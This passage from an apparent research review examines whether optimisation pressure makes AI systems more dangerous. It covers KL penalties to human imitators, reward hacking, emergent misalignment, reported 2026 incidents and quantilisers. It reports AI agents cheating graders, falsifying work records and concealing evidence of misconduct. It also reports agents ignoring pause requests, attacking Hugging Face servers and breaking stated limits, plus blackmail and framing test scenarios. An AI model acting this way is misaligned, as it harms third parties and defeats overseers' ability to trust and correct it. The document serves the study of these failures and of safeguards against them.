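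### Power that no person has had

A reader of a forum post about Cohen and Hutter's paper pointed out a weakness in the simple argument. No human has controlled humanity because none has been able to, which doesn't show that nobody would choose to. He wrote that we have "zero data" on what people would do if they suddenly gained such power. He agreed that imitators are probably safe, but his reason was that he doubted imitation would make them extremely powerful.

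A defender replied that most people have little interest in ever more resources, and that someone who received $10 million probably wouldn't take great risks to turn it into $10 trillion. The defender added that people tend to gain power gradually, so a faithful imitator would too. The critic answered that people gain power gradually because they have no faster way. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent if they could keep and spend it.

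The critic and the defender were partly arguing about different outcomes. Someone who would seize power might not want everyone to die, so the critic's objection is stronger against the claim that imitators wouldn't seek control than against the claim that they wouldn't cause extinction. Another reader pointed out that some people do want human extinction, or at least a much smaller population. The defender thought such groups couldn't afford to train the most powerful models, which is an argument about cost rather than imitation.

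The same gap in the data affects less dramatic cases. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?* worried that people, and therefore imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. Running thousands of copies of a person at high speed would put the copies in circumstances no person has faced. The record of human behaviour is good evidence of how an imitator will behave when doing human work under human conditions, but that evidence becomes weaker as developers give the imitator more power.

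### Asking for more than people can do

An accurate imitator can still produce something dangerous if the user asks it to predict the wrong thing. One reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined a model trained only on chess games between humans, which would learn to play as people do and lose badly to a chess engine. Another replied that written records often give the result before the moves, so a good enough predictor might play better than any human if given a record that announced a win for White and left the moves blank. The first reader thought a program built to win would still be far better.

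Prompting a model in this way is called *conditioning*, because the model predicts what would follow if the prompt were true. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger and colleagues describe it as the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from models like these. But they warn that it could go badly wrong if a model predicts the output of another AI system, possibly without the user realising it.

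Suppose a prompt presents a brilliant solution to a problem that no person has solved, and the model must fill in the text. Suppose also that AI systems write 1% of documents like this, and that their documents are 1,000 times as likely as human ones to contain such a good solution. The probability that an AI wrote the document is then about 91%. If AI documents were only ten times as likely to contain one, the probability would be about 9%.

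These figures are invented, but they show why demanding better work can make the model less likely to imitate a person. If some of the AI systems it might predict have harmful aims, a perfectly accurate prediction could include a harmful plan, even if the model has no hidden goal of its own. The demand also acts as optimisation pressure, because it steers the model towards outputs that people rarely write.

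Hubinger and colleagues think developers can largely deal with this by choosing prompts that lead the model to predict humans. That should work well for tasks that a talented group of people could complete. For work well beyond human ability, it is harder to write a prompt for which a human author is still the most likely explanation.

Danger can also arise when somebody acts on the output. Yudkowsky argued that a model able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan, and that this ability might lead it to seek control. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine inside a model only returns a plan. A plan for getting computers manufactured might specify emails to send and payments to make, but no computers get made until something carries out those steps.

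There is a good argument that a passive model would not take over by itself. But a user could easily have the model's plan carried out by giving it to an assistant with an email account and access to a bank. The 2022 essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues that the danger comes more from the strength of the plan than from the program that wrote it. The risk is greatest if the user asks for a plan better than any person could write, because people may then be unable to tell why it works.

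### Staying close to an imitator of a person

Developers often keep a model close to its pre-trained version during reward training by penalising KL divergence from that version. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask whether an agent that stays close to an imitator of a trusted person must also stay close to that person.

Limiting an agent's KL divergence from an imitator doesn't necessarily keep the agent close to the person being imitated. Suppose a person would never sabotage her work, but the imitator gives sabotage a probability of one in 1,000 because its training data don't rule this out. The person's KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual standard. An agent that always sabotages the work has a divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the person, because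 she would never do it.

More data might be expected to fix this by making the imitator more certain. Cohen and colleagues prove that it helps very little, at least for an idealised imitator that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express. Before it sees any data, it gives a hypothesis that needs a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler ones start with more weight. Their proof works roughly as follows:

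1. Take any hypothesis that fits the human record so far.
2. Add a rule to it, so that if some event E happens, the actor switches to a plan that earns nearly the highest possible score.
3. If E has never happened, both versions have made identical predictions, and no amount of past data favours the original.
4. If the extra rule takes Δ bits to write, the altered version keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight.
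5. The imitator therefore gives the high-scoring plan a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ) once E has happened, and an agent can follow it with certainty at a cost of about Δ bits of KL divergence.

The length of the extra rule is

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d

where K is the length of the shortest program that computes something. U is the score the agent maximises, and E is the new event. The third term covers a number that the search for a plan needs, which combines the target score v with the probability ξ that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for the search itself.

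If E is the start of the year 2030, a short program can recognise it. If the whole rule takes 20 bits, the imitator would give the plan a probability of about one in a million, and adopting it would add about 13.9 nats to the agent's KL divergence from the imitator. This increase happens only once, however long the agent follows the plan. If the only way to keep the score near its maximum is to stop people from interfering, an agent allowed this much divergence could do that, even if the people in the training data never would.

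As the training data grows, simple events that haven't happened yet become scarcer, so K(E) rises. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so in practice it hardly grows at all. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions even after developers have collected enormous datasets.

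Twenty bits is far too short for a real planning program. A rule of 1,000 bits would use about 693 nats of divergence. Even a careful developer might allow that much, because the budget in the theorem covers everything the agent does over its lifetime. A penalty that kept divergence to 0.01 nats per token would allow 10,000 nats over a million tokens.

The theorem shows that such a plan exists within the budget, but training may not find it. The theorem also concerns an ideal reasoner that nobody can build. Cohen and colleagues think it is still relevant, because a careful and open-minded system should not readily rule out simple behaviour in a new situation.

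### A teacher who says nothing

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a model that had learned only to predict text, wrote the student's lines. After each student reply, a second program scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. A copy of Mixtral without this reward training served as the base model.

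Most developers subtract a penalty for each token, but Cohen and colleagues found that a high enough reward could outweigh it. They built a network whose total KL divergence over a whole conversation couldn't exceed a fixed budget. They trained four teachers with a budget of 10 nats and three with a budget of 20. They left out one of the 10-nat teachers, which earned much less reward than the others.

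The teachers learned to say nothing, because their silence encouraged the student to stay silent too, and an empty reply scored 0.5, which was safer than risking an unhappy one. A teacher with 20 nats could establish this pattern early and continue it using few additional nats, since an empty line is easy to predict after several others. It also switched to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. Teachers with 10 nats managed this only some of the time.

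A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the base model would produce it about once in 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, these teachers' behaviour was further from that of real people than from that of the model trained to imitate people.

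GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of conversations and usually preferred the one with less optimisation.

| Comparison | Share of comparisons won by the less optimised teacher |
|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | 84.7% |
| Base model against 20 nats | 88.7% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% |

Empty replies were about as common in longer conversations as in shorter ones at a total budget of 10 nats, and more common at 20, even though the average divergence per token was lower.

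The experiment supports the part of the theory in which an agent incurs a one-time penalty to reach a simple pattern that people wouldn't follow. It doesn't show that plans with nearly maximal reward are usually simple, which the theorem also requires. An unresponsive teacher is useless but not dangerous, and Cohen and colleagues say their models were too weak to show the full failure they predict.

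### An imitator that asks for help

Their proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all its hypotheses. The cautious version keeps only the leading hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. In this invented example, three hypotheses remain.

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Cautious imitator |
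|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 90% | 85% | 80% | 80% |
| Ask for more detail | 8% | 14.9% | 20% | 8% |
| Sabotage the work | 2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

The cautious imitator's probabilities add up to 88%. The other 12% of the time, it asks a person what to do.

The cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the real person would, provided the correct hypothesis is among those it keeps. An agent within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person. If the person would never sabotage her work, no agent with a finite budget can sabotage it. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

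The imitator would ask for help often at first, but an earlier theorem shows that the cubes of its chance of asking at each step add up to a finite total over all time. The chance of asking must therefore fall towards zero, though the finite total alone doesn't determine how soon.

Nobody knows how to build the cautious imitator efficiently. Developers could train several models and use the lowest probability that any of them assigns to an action, but all the models might overlook the same possibility. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every important hypothesis. The guarantee also limits how far an agent can exceed human ability, because it restricts behaviour that no person would ever show, and such behaviour is sometimes the reason for wanting a superhuman system.

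### How much of the imitator remains

In October 2024, Cohen and colleagues described all the leading language models as reinforcement learning agents with a KL penalty for departing from a purely predictive model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives a reason to think of a model trained this way as a revised imitator. The best solution to the training problem is the one we would reach by taking the predictive model as our starting belief and updating it with the reward as evidence.

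The strength of the penalty, β, determines how closely the optimised model follows the predictive model. Suppose the predictive model would take a certain action once in a million attempts, and that action earns one point more than any other. The optimised model takes it about 2.7 times in a million when β is 1, and 99.8% of the time when β is 0.05. Both are revised versions of the predictive model, but only the one with β at 1 behaves much like an imitator.

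Current models go through heavy reinforcement learning after pre-training. They still write in human language, and much of their reasoning probably started as a copy of human reasoning. But Cohen and Hutter's case rests on training that corrects every departure from human behaviour, and reward training corrects a departure only if it lowers the score or the penalty for it is large enough. Cohen and Hutter themselves contrast imitators with agents trained to be as competent as possible over long periods.

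Pre-training therefore gives these models a relatively safe starting point, and further reward training can move them away from it. Measuring how far a model has moved over a whole task would be more informative than averaging over tokens, as the example of the silent teachers shows. But this would still only measure distance from the base model, and a model can be close to its base model while being far from any real person.

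## 2016 to 2026: whether harm, and not only poor quality, grows with pressure

The silent teachers did no harm, and neither did the program that steered a boat in circles to collect points. That program is the best-known early case of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a proxy by means its designers didn't intend. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes how it played CoastRunners, a game that gives points for hitting targets along a race course. OpenAI had assumed these points would reflect how well the program raced. Instead, the program circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but it scored 20% more than human players on average.

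Clark and Amodei called this harmless in a game but warned that similar mistakes could lead to dangerous actions elsewhere. They suggested, among other remedies, having the program copy people, most of whom try to finish the race. We can't tell from this episode whether harm grows with pressure, because nobody could get hurt and OpenAI described only one program.

### Abrupt changes in simulated worlds

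Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, compared stronger and weaker systems on nine flawed proxies they built for four simulated tasks: traffic control, COVID response, insulin dosing and an Atari game about flying a plane. They defined strength as the range of policies a system could effectively search. That range depends on the size of the system's neural network, how long it trains, how finely it controls its actions and how well it observes its surroundings, so the measure mixes optimisation pressure with capability. They mainly varied network size, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

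The true reward fell with five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases it fell abruptly. In one traffic task, the system controlled a car joining a busy motorway. The true objective included short journeys, but the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks merged the car into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones stopped it before it could join and left it there.

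An example with invented figures shows why this scores well. Suppose 20 cars travel at 25 metres per second if nobody joins them, and all 21 travel at 23 if the last car merges. If the last car stays still instead, the average speed is 23.8, which is a better score. But if it waits for an hour, the average time for a 10-kilometre journey rises from about 7 minutes to 9.5. Its passengers bear all of the delay, and everyone else arrives slightly sooner.

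A half-completed merge would probably slow the traffic and score badly, which may be why the behaviour changed suddenly. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from weaker systems won't catch every failure of this kind.

A fall in true reward isn't always dangerous, though. In the COVID task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because it also penalised the political damage from acting before the public could see a threat. Some people would still prefer the earlier restrictions.

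Other proxies did no damage. One rewarded the Atari plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks did well on both measures because they survived longer and passed more checkpoints. The result can also depend on how the pressure increases. A proxy that gave too little weight to smooth flying counted as harmless in the main comparison, but training on it for longer eventually lowered the true reward.

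### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

In those simulations, the harm came directly from whatever raised the score. Language models may also become harmful less directly, if learning to cheat on one kind of task makes them misbehave on others.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks whose tests a model could pass without solving the problem. Models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims, as Jose and Stastny recount in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026). The most reliable remedy was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. The models still cheated but didn't develop the wider misconduct.

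Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a publicly available model, and 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Hints in the prompt described ways to cheat. Jose and Stastny then tested the model in unrelated scenarios. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from introducing a system that would detect AI misconduct. In another, it could frame a human colleague to gain a larger role.

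Misconduct rose at about the time cheating began, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Models trained without the loopholes also behaved better. With inoculation prompting, the model cheated but scored about the same on misconduct as models that didn't cheat. All these models had the same amount of training, so the amount of pressure can't explain the differences by itself, and what the model learned from cheating seems to matter too.

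The remedy may be fragile. Jose and Stastny tried to prepare a model by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a way to help developers find weaknesses. The model came to describe cheating favourably but ended up more misaligned than models without this preparation. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

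*Countdown-Code* (2026) found that cheating learned in a small, open test environment carried over to unfamiliar kinds of task, even in weak models. This is evidence that cheating can spread, a narrower result than finding blackmail or sabotage. Jose and Stastny supplied both the loopholes and the hints in their experiment, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training leads to wider misconduct.

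### Three estimates of one model's ability

By June 2026, cheating had made it difficult to measure what a leading model could do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the estimate depended on how METR scored the model's attempts to cheat.

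| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software, though it notes that prompts and task wording can affect the rate.

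Cheating on a test can hide how capable a system is from the people who must decide what safeguards it needs, even if it doesn't directly hurt anyone. OpenAI had also told METR about more worrying incidents, including some in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misconduct. METR found it partly reassuring that OpenAI had caught such open misbehaviour. If a later model showed much less of it, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can encourage such concealment.

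### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. For each task, an agent (a copy of a model working on its own) had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

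METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Within hours of starting to communicate, they had worked out how to produce the hidden strings without doing the tasks. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any string obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to make the record seem legitimate.

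OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise the agents' scores. The agents caused real harm while trying to pass a stricter test than the one they faced. A developer who watched only the scores would have seen no sign of the harm.

The incident provides some direct evidence about pressure. OpenAI says in its technical report that cheating increased during the training runs behind the models involved. In one run, models also probed forbidden parts of the computer system more often, and training sometimes rewarded this. Unauthorised communication stayed about as common, but serious cases rose sharply. During the July tests, agents were more likely to join the message board when they used more reasoning effort.

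These trends fit the claim that danger grows with pressure, but OpenAI examined these runs because the resulting models had misbehaved, so the runs may not be typical. METR can't confirm the trends because training was outside its investigation. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the records.

The tasks were also faulty. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Many of these agents were under pressure to do something impossible, and they rarely gave up.

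OpenAI had also reduced its usual safeguards. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI's ordinary product instructions and software cut the models' tendency to break into outside systems more than 100-fold. How people deploy a trained model can evidently make it much more or less dangerous.

The incident is also relevant to schemes that combine many copies of an imitated person. One agent paused after recognising that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on a real company's systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that agents didn't consistently distrust goals they received from one another. The agents were heavily reward-trained models, not faithful copies of a careful person, so the incident didn't test HCH. But messages between copies did help lead the group astray, as Christiano and Wentworth had worried they could.

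### A more persistent model

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at complex tasks and less likely to leave them unfinished, but worse at staying within the limits users had set and less reliable in explaining what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying "there's a trade-off".

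Training that rewards finished tasks might produce this combination, since limits on what an agent may do can be obstacles to finishing. OpenAI hasn't established that this was the cause. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI plans to investigate, keep the same base model and use further reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. If this works, more optimisation against a better proxy will have made the system safer.

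The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra attacked even after the institute had explicitly told it that such targets were off limits.

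These tests ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may sometimes have realised it was in a simulation. The comparison also counts only completed attacks, so a model that was willing to attack but not skilled enough to finish would count as safe. The rise could therefore reflect greater skill as well as greater willingness to ignore limits.

### From automated scorers to people

Most of these systems had automated scorers. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents in the July incident tried to thwart human reviewers. Some ways of cheating, such as changing the scoring software, have no direct equivalent when a person is the judge. People can also become suspicious and investigate things that a fixed test was not written to check.

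A person who can't watch every step has to rely on the model's account of its work. The agents in July tried to alter the records they expected an automated judge to read, and a person reading those records could be misled too. METR found successful falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of it small in scale. GPT-6.1 Astra's unreliable reports are a more direct problem for human judgement, because users would have relied on them.

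Wen and colleagues had already shown that training a model can make people approve more of its wrong answers. In the newer evidence, the answer being judged may be an agent's report of actions that had effects outside the conversation. A user who approves a false report may leave the harm in place and, if developers train on her rating, reward the behaviour that caused it.

### Whether errors become more random

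A system that pursues the wrong goal consistently is dangerous in a different way from one that makes unpredictable mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two by giving models the same tasks many times. They divided the error into a systematic part, the *bias*, and a part that varied between attempts, the *variance*:

error = bias² + variance

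Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *incoherence*. On science questions and programming tasks, incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took, even when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. Larger models became more coherent on easy questions but tended to become less coherent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

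This is evidence against the picture of a single-minded, power-seeking system, which the argument for danger by default relies on. It is weaker evidence against the claim that pressure increases danger, because accidents can be serious too.

Incoherence is also a share of the total error, so it can rise while systematic error grows too. Suppose bias² and variance are both 0.10 on short tasks, and are 0.15 and 0.35 on long ones. Incoherence rises from 50% to 70%, but the systematic error (bias²) also grows by half. Hägele and colleagues also found that incoherence fell when they gave models a larger reasoning budget. Long, erratic attempts may therefore be a sign that a model is struggling rather than a result of letting it reason for longer.

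Best-of-n selection can make random errors systematic, because it consistently favours attempts that the proxy overrates. Hägele and colleagues tested models that were already trained, so their results don't show how training against a flawed proxy changes the balance between random and systematic errors.

OpenAI describes the agents in July interfering with one another's work and ignoring requests to pause, yet hundreds of them spent days trying to satisfy the scorer. Although individual agents acted in disorderly ways, the group still pursued a harmful plan.

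### Separating pressure from capability and faulty tasks

Wang and colleagues argue that cheating escalates as pressure increases, from padding answers to manipulating the evaluator and finally tampering with tests or tools. But growing capability and access could produce the same sequence, since a model can't tamper with a test until it has tools that can reach the test and the skill to use them.

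The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of training. It compared two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks and found that reinforcement learning was associated with substantially more reward hacking. Differences in the tasks or tools can't explain this result, but the training also changed the model's capabilities, which may account for some of it.

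Capability alone may have the opposite effect. *SpecBench* (2026) gave programming agents a set of visible tests, then also scored their programs on hidden ones. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, though even the strongest had one. The benchmark counts this gap as reward hacking, but a weak model making an honest attempt could also pass the simple visible tests and fail the harder hidden ones.

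Faulty tasks seem to explain much of the cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) applied the same reinforcement learning method to two models, using either ordinary programming tasks or tasks that allowed cheating. In one test, the models cheated 0.5% and 6.4% of the time after ordinary training, and 52% and 13% of the time after training on the exploitable tasks. In a second test, ordinary training reduced cheating below its original rate. But ordinary training also increased lying on a separate test, from 18.6% to 25.2% in one model and from 18.2% to 22.7% in the other, even though nobody had deliberately put loopholes in the training tasks.

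## 2016 to 2026: attempts to limit optimisation

Developers can remove a loophole from a training task only after somebody has found it. Another approach is to limit how hard a system optimises, so that it makes less use of errors in its proxy that nobody has found. The limit must restrict the system where the proxy fails, and developers must be able to set it before they see the failure. The system must also stay useful enough that people want it.

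### Picking at random from the best options

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantiliser* in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by proxy score. It then picks an action at random from the top fraction q, weighting each by its probability in the base distribution. When q is 1, it imitates the person. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions the person might take.

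Let D(a) be the base probability of an action and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser takes it. Restricting the choice to the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each qualifying action by at most 1/q and reduces the rest to zero, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

If C(a) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, we can multiply both sides by C(a) and add up over all actions:

expected harm of the quantiliser ≤ (expected harm under D)/q

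MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a 10% quantiliser does at most 10 times as much expected harm as the base distribution, and a 1% quantiliser at most 100 times. Each extra bit of selection can at most double the expected harm. These limits hold even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it.

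In the earlier example, one answer in 1,000 fools the judge, who scores it 10 although it is worth −20. Before selection, these answers reduce the average true value by 0.02.

| Fraction kept (q) | Share of chosen answers that fool the judge | Limit on expected harm (0.02/q) | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 10% | 2 | −0.3 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 20 | −20 |

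At 10%, honest answers make up 99% of the selection and are worth about 1.24 on average, so the expected true value is 0.99 × 1.24 − 0.01 × 20, or about 1.0. The harm reaches the limit in every row because the fooling answers have the highest scores.

The best q in this example is about 7%, but a developer could work that out only if she knew how common the fooling answers were. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) takes the threshold as given and leaves open when an agent could set it for itself.

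### What the bound depends on

The bound is a multiple of the harm the base distribution already contains. If one in a million of a person's plans would cause a disaster, a 1% quantiliser could choose such a plan up to once in 10,000 times. If the base is a learned imitator that wrongly gives sabotage a probability of one in 1,000, a 0.1% quantiliser might sabotage its work every time. A KL limit to a learned imitator can fail for the same reason. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from, which is probably the hardest practical question about quantilisers.

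The proof also assumes that the effects missing from the proxy are harmful or neutral. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what happens when they can also be good. Suppose one in 1,000 of a person's plans does enormous harm, and another one in 1,000 prevents an equal amount. These effects cancel out on average, but a quantiliser might keep the harmful plans and exclude the helpful ones. Carey proves that if the missing effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

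Repeated choices can weaken the bound too. If each day's choice can do harm only on that day, a 10% quantiliser still does at most 10 times as much expected harm over ten days as the person would. But some disasters require a particular sequence of actions. Suppose a disaster takes ten steps, one a day, and the person has an independent 10% chance of taking each. Her chance of taking all ten is one in 10 billion. A quantiliser whose proxy favours those steps could take all ten, which would make the disaster 10 billion times as likely. Picking a complete ten-day plan from the top 10% would restore the limit of 10 times, but the base distribution would then have to cover complete plans.

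Carey tested quantilisers on human demonstrations of three simple games with flawed proxies. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although the true aim was to keep moving forward without falling. The quantilisers beat systems trained to maximise the proxy in all three games, but beat plain imitation only in the hopping task. The bound applied only in a pinball game, where they did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey notes that the quantilisers learned from a limited number of demonstrations and only approximated the ideal version.

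### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty also keeps a system near its base distribution. Unlike a quantiliser, which gives an answer no extra weight for scoring far above the threshold, a KL penalty of strength β lets an answer's weight keep growing in proportion to e^(score/β).

In the example with the fooled judge, when β is 2, about 10% of the policy's answers fool the judge and the expected true value is −1.6, even though the KL divergence is only 0.6 nats. The 10% quantiliser has a larger divergence, 2.3 nats, but only 1% of its answers fool the judge. No value of β raises the expected true value above about 0.06.

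Capping the judge's scores at 4 would help. With β at 1, about 2% of answers would then fool the judge, and the expected true value would be about 0.5. But to choose a sensible cap, the developer must know roughly how high an answer can score without fooling the judge.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, note that a KL penalty doesn't correct the reward model's errors and also discourages real improvements. They trained summarisers and chat assistants with penalties of different strengths. When the penalty was weak, scores from a larger reward model, used as the judge, sometimes fell even as the training objective improved.

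Early stopping means ending training before quality falls. It worked for the Reddit summarisers because people could see when the summaries got worse, but a poor judge can miss the decline. Eisenstein and colleagues used two automatic judges, one trained on the same preference data as the reward models and one that was not. The second detected more over-optimisation, so a developer who relied on the first might have stopped too late.

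Stopping early can also miss a better policy, because longer training under a fixed penalty may find one at the same distance from the base model. If Maier and colleagues are right that nobody can predict the breaking point, developers must choose both the penalty and the stopping time partly by trial and error. Trial and error is acceptable when failure means a clumsy summary, but not when people can't reverse the failure.

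### Asking several reward models

An answer that scores highly because of one reward model's mistake may not score highly with another. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two cautious ways to combine several models, both from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). One uses the lowest score any model gives, and the other penalises answers whose scores differ between models. If three models score an answer at 9, 2 and 1, the first method gives it a 1, while averaging would give it a 4.

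Eisenstein and colleagues pre-trained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then turned each into five reward models, making 25 for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet when two reward models from different pre-training runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

The researchers then used the largest of these models to select summaries. A bigger reward model scored the selected summaries higher than unselected ones 85.3% of the time when a single model chose them, 87.3% when a group of five with shared pre-training did, and 90% when the five had separate pre-training.

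But no group could correct a mistake that all its members shared. Lists appeared in about 8% of the assistant answers that people had compared, but in roughly half of the answers after reinforcement learning with a group of five. Summaries doubled in length. These faults are minor, but if every member overrated persuasive false reports, the group would fail to correct that too.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why adding more judges has limited value. If J judges each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then

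variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With a correlation of 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to 60% of one judge's, and 100 judges reduce it only to 50.5%. No number of judges can bring it below 50%.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every judge overrates an answer by three points, the scores look exactly as they would if the answer were three points better. Disagreement reveals only the errors that judges don't share, so detecting shared errors takes outside evidence, such as running a program to see whether it works.

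If extreme errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution, the winning score can be expected to overstate true value by at most √(2v ln K), apart from any constant bias. Here K is the number of answers searched and v is approximately the variance of the average error. If v is 0.6, the limit is 2.9 points for 1,000 answers and 4.1 for a million. The limit grows slowly as more answers are searched, but developers can't estimate v from the judges' scores alone.

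### Limiting where a system goes

Small changes in each action can add up to a very different result. *Correlated Proxies* gives the example of a system that controls insulin doses using a proxy that puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The system learns to give slightly less insulin at each step than its base policy would. Each dose looks normal, but the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

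*Correlated Proxies* therefore limits changes in the *occupancy measure*, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. It also replaces KL divergence with the *χ² divergence*, the average ratio of new to old probabilities, minus 1, which penalises large increases in rare behaviour more heavily. If a policy raises the share of answers that fool the judge from 0.1% to 1%, the KL divergence is 0.014 nats and the χ² divergence is 0.08. If the share rises to 10% instead, the KL divergence is 0.37 nats and the χ² divergence is 9.8.

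The paper's theorem gives a lower limit on the change in true reward. It leads to an objective that subtracts a multiple λ of the square root of the χ² divergence from the proxy reward, where

λ = σ√(1 − r²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy, and r is its correlation with the true reward. A more reliable proxy needs a weaker penalty. When r is 0.5, λ is 87% of σ, and when r is 0.99 it is 14%.

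The table gives the median true reward in three simulations, using the best penalty strength tested for each method. Higher numbers are better, and the rows use different scales.

| Simulation | No limit | Base policy | KL limit on actions | χ² limit on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
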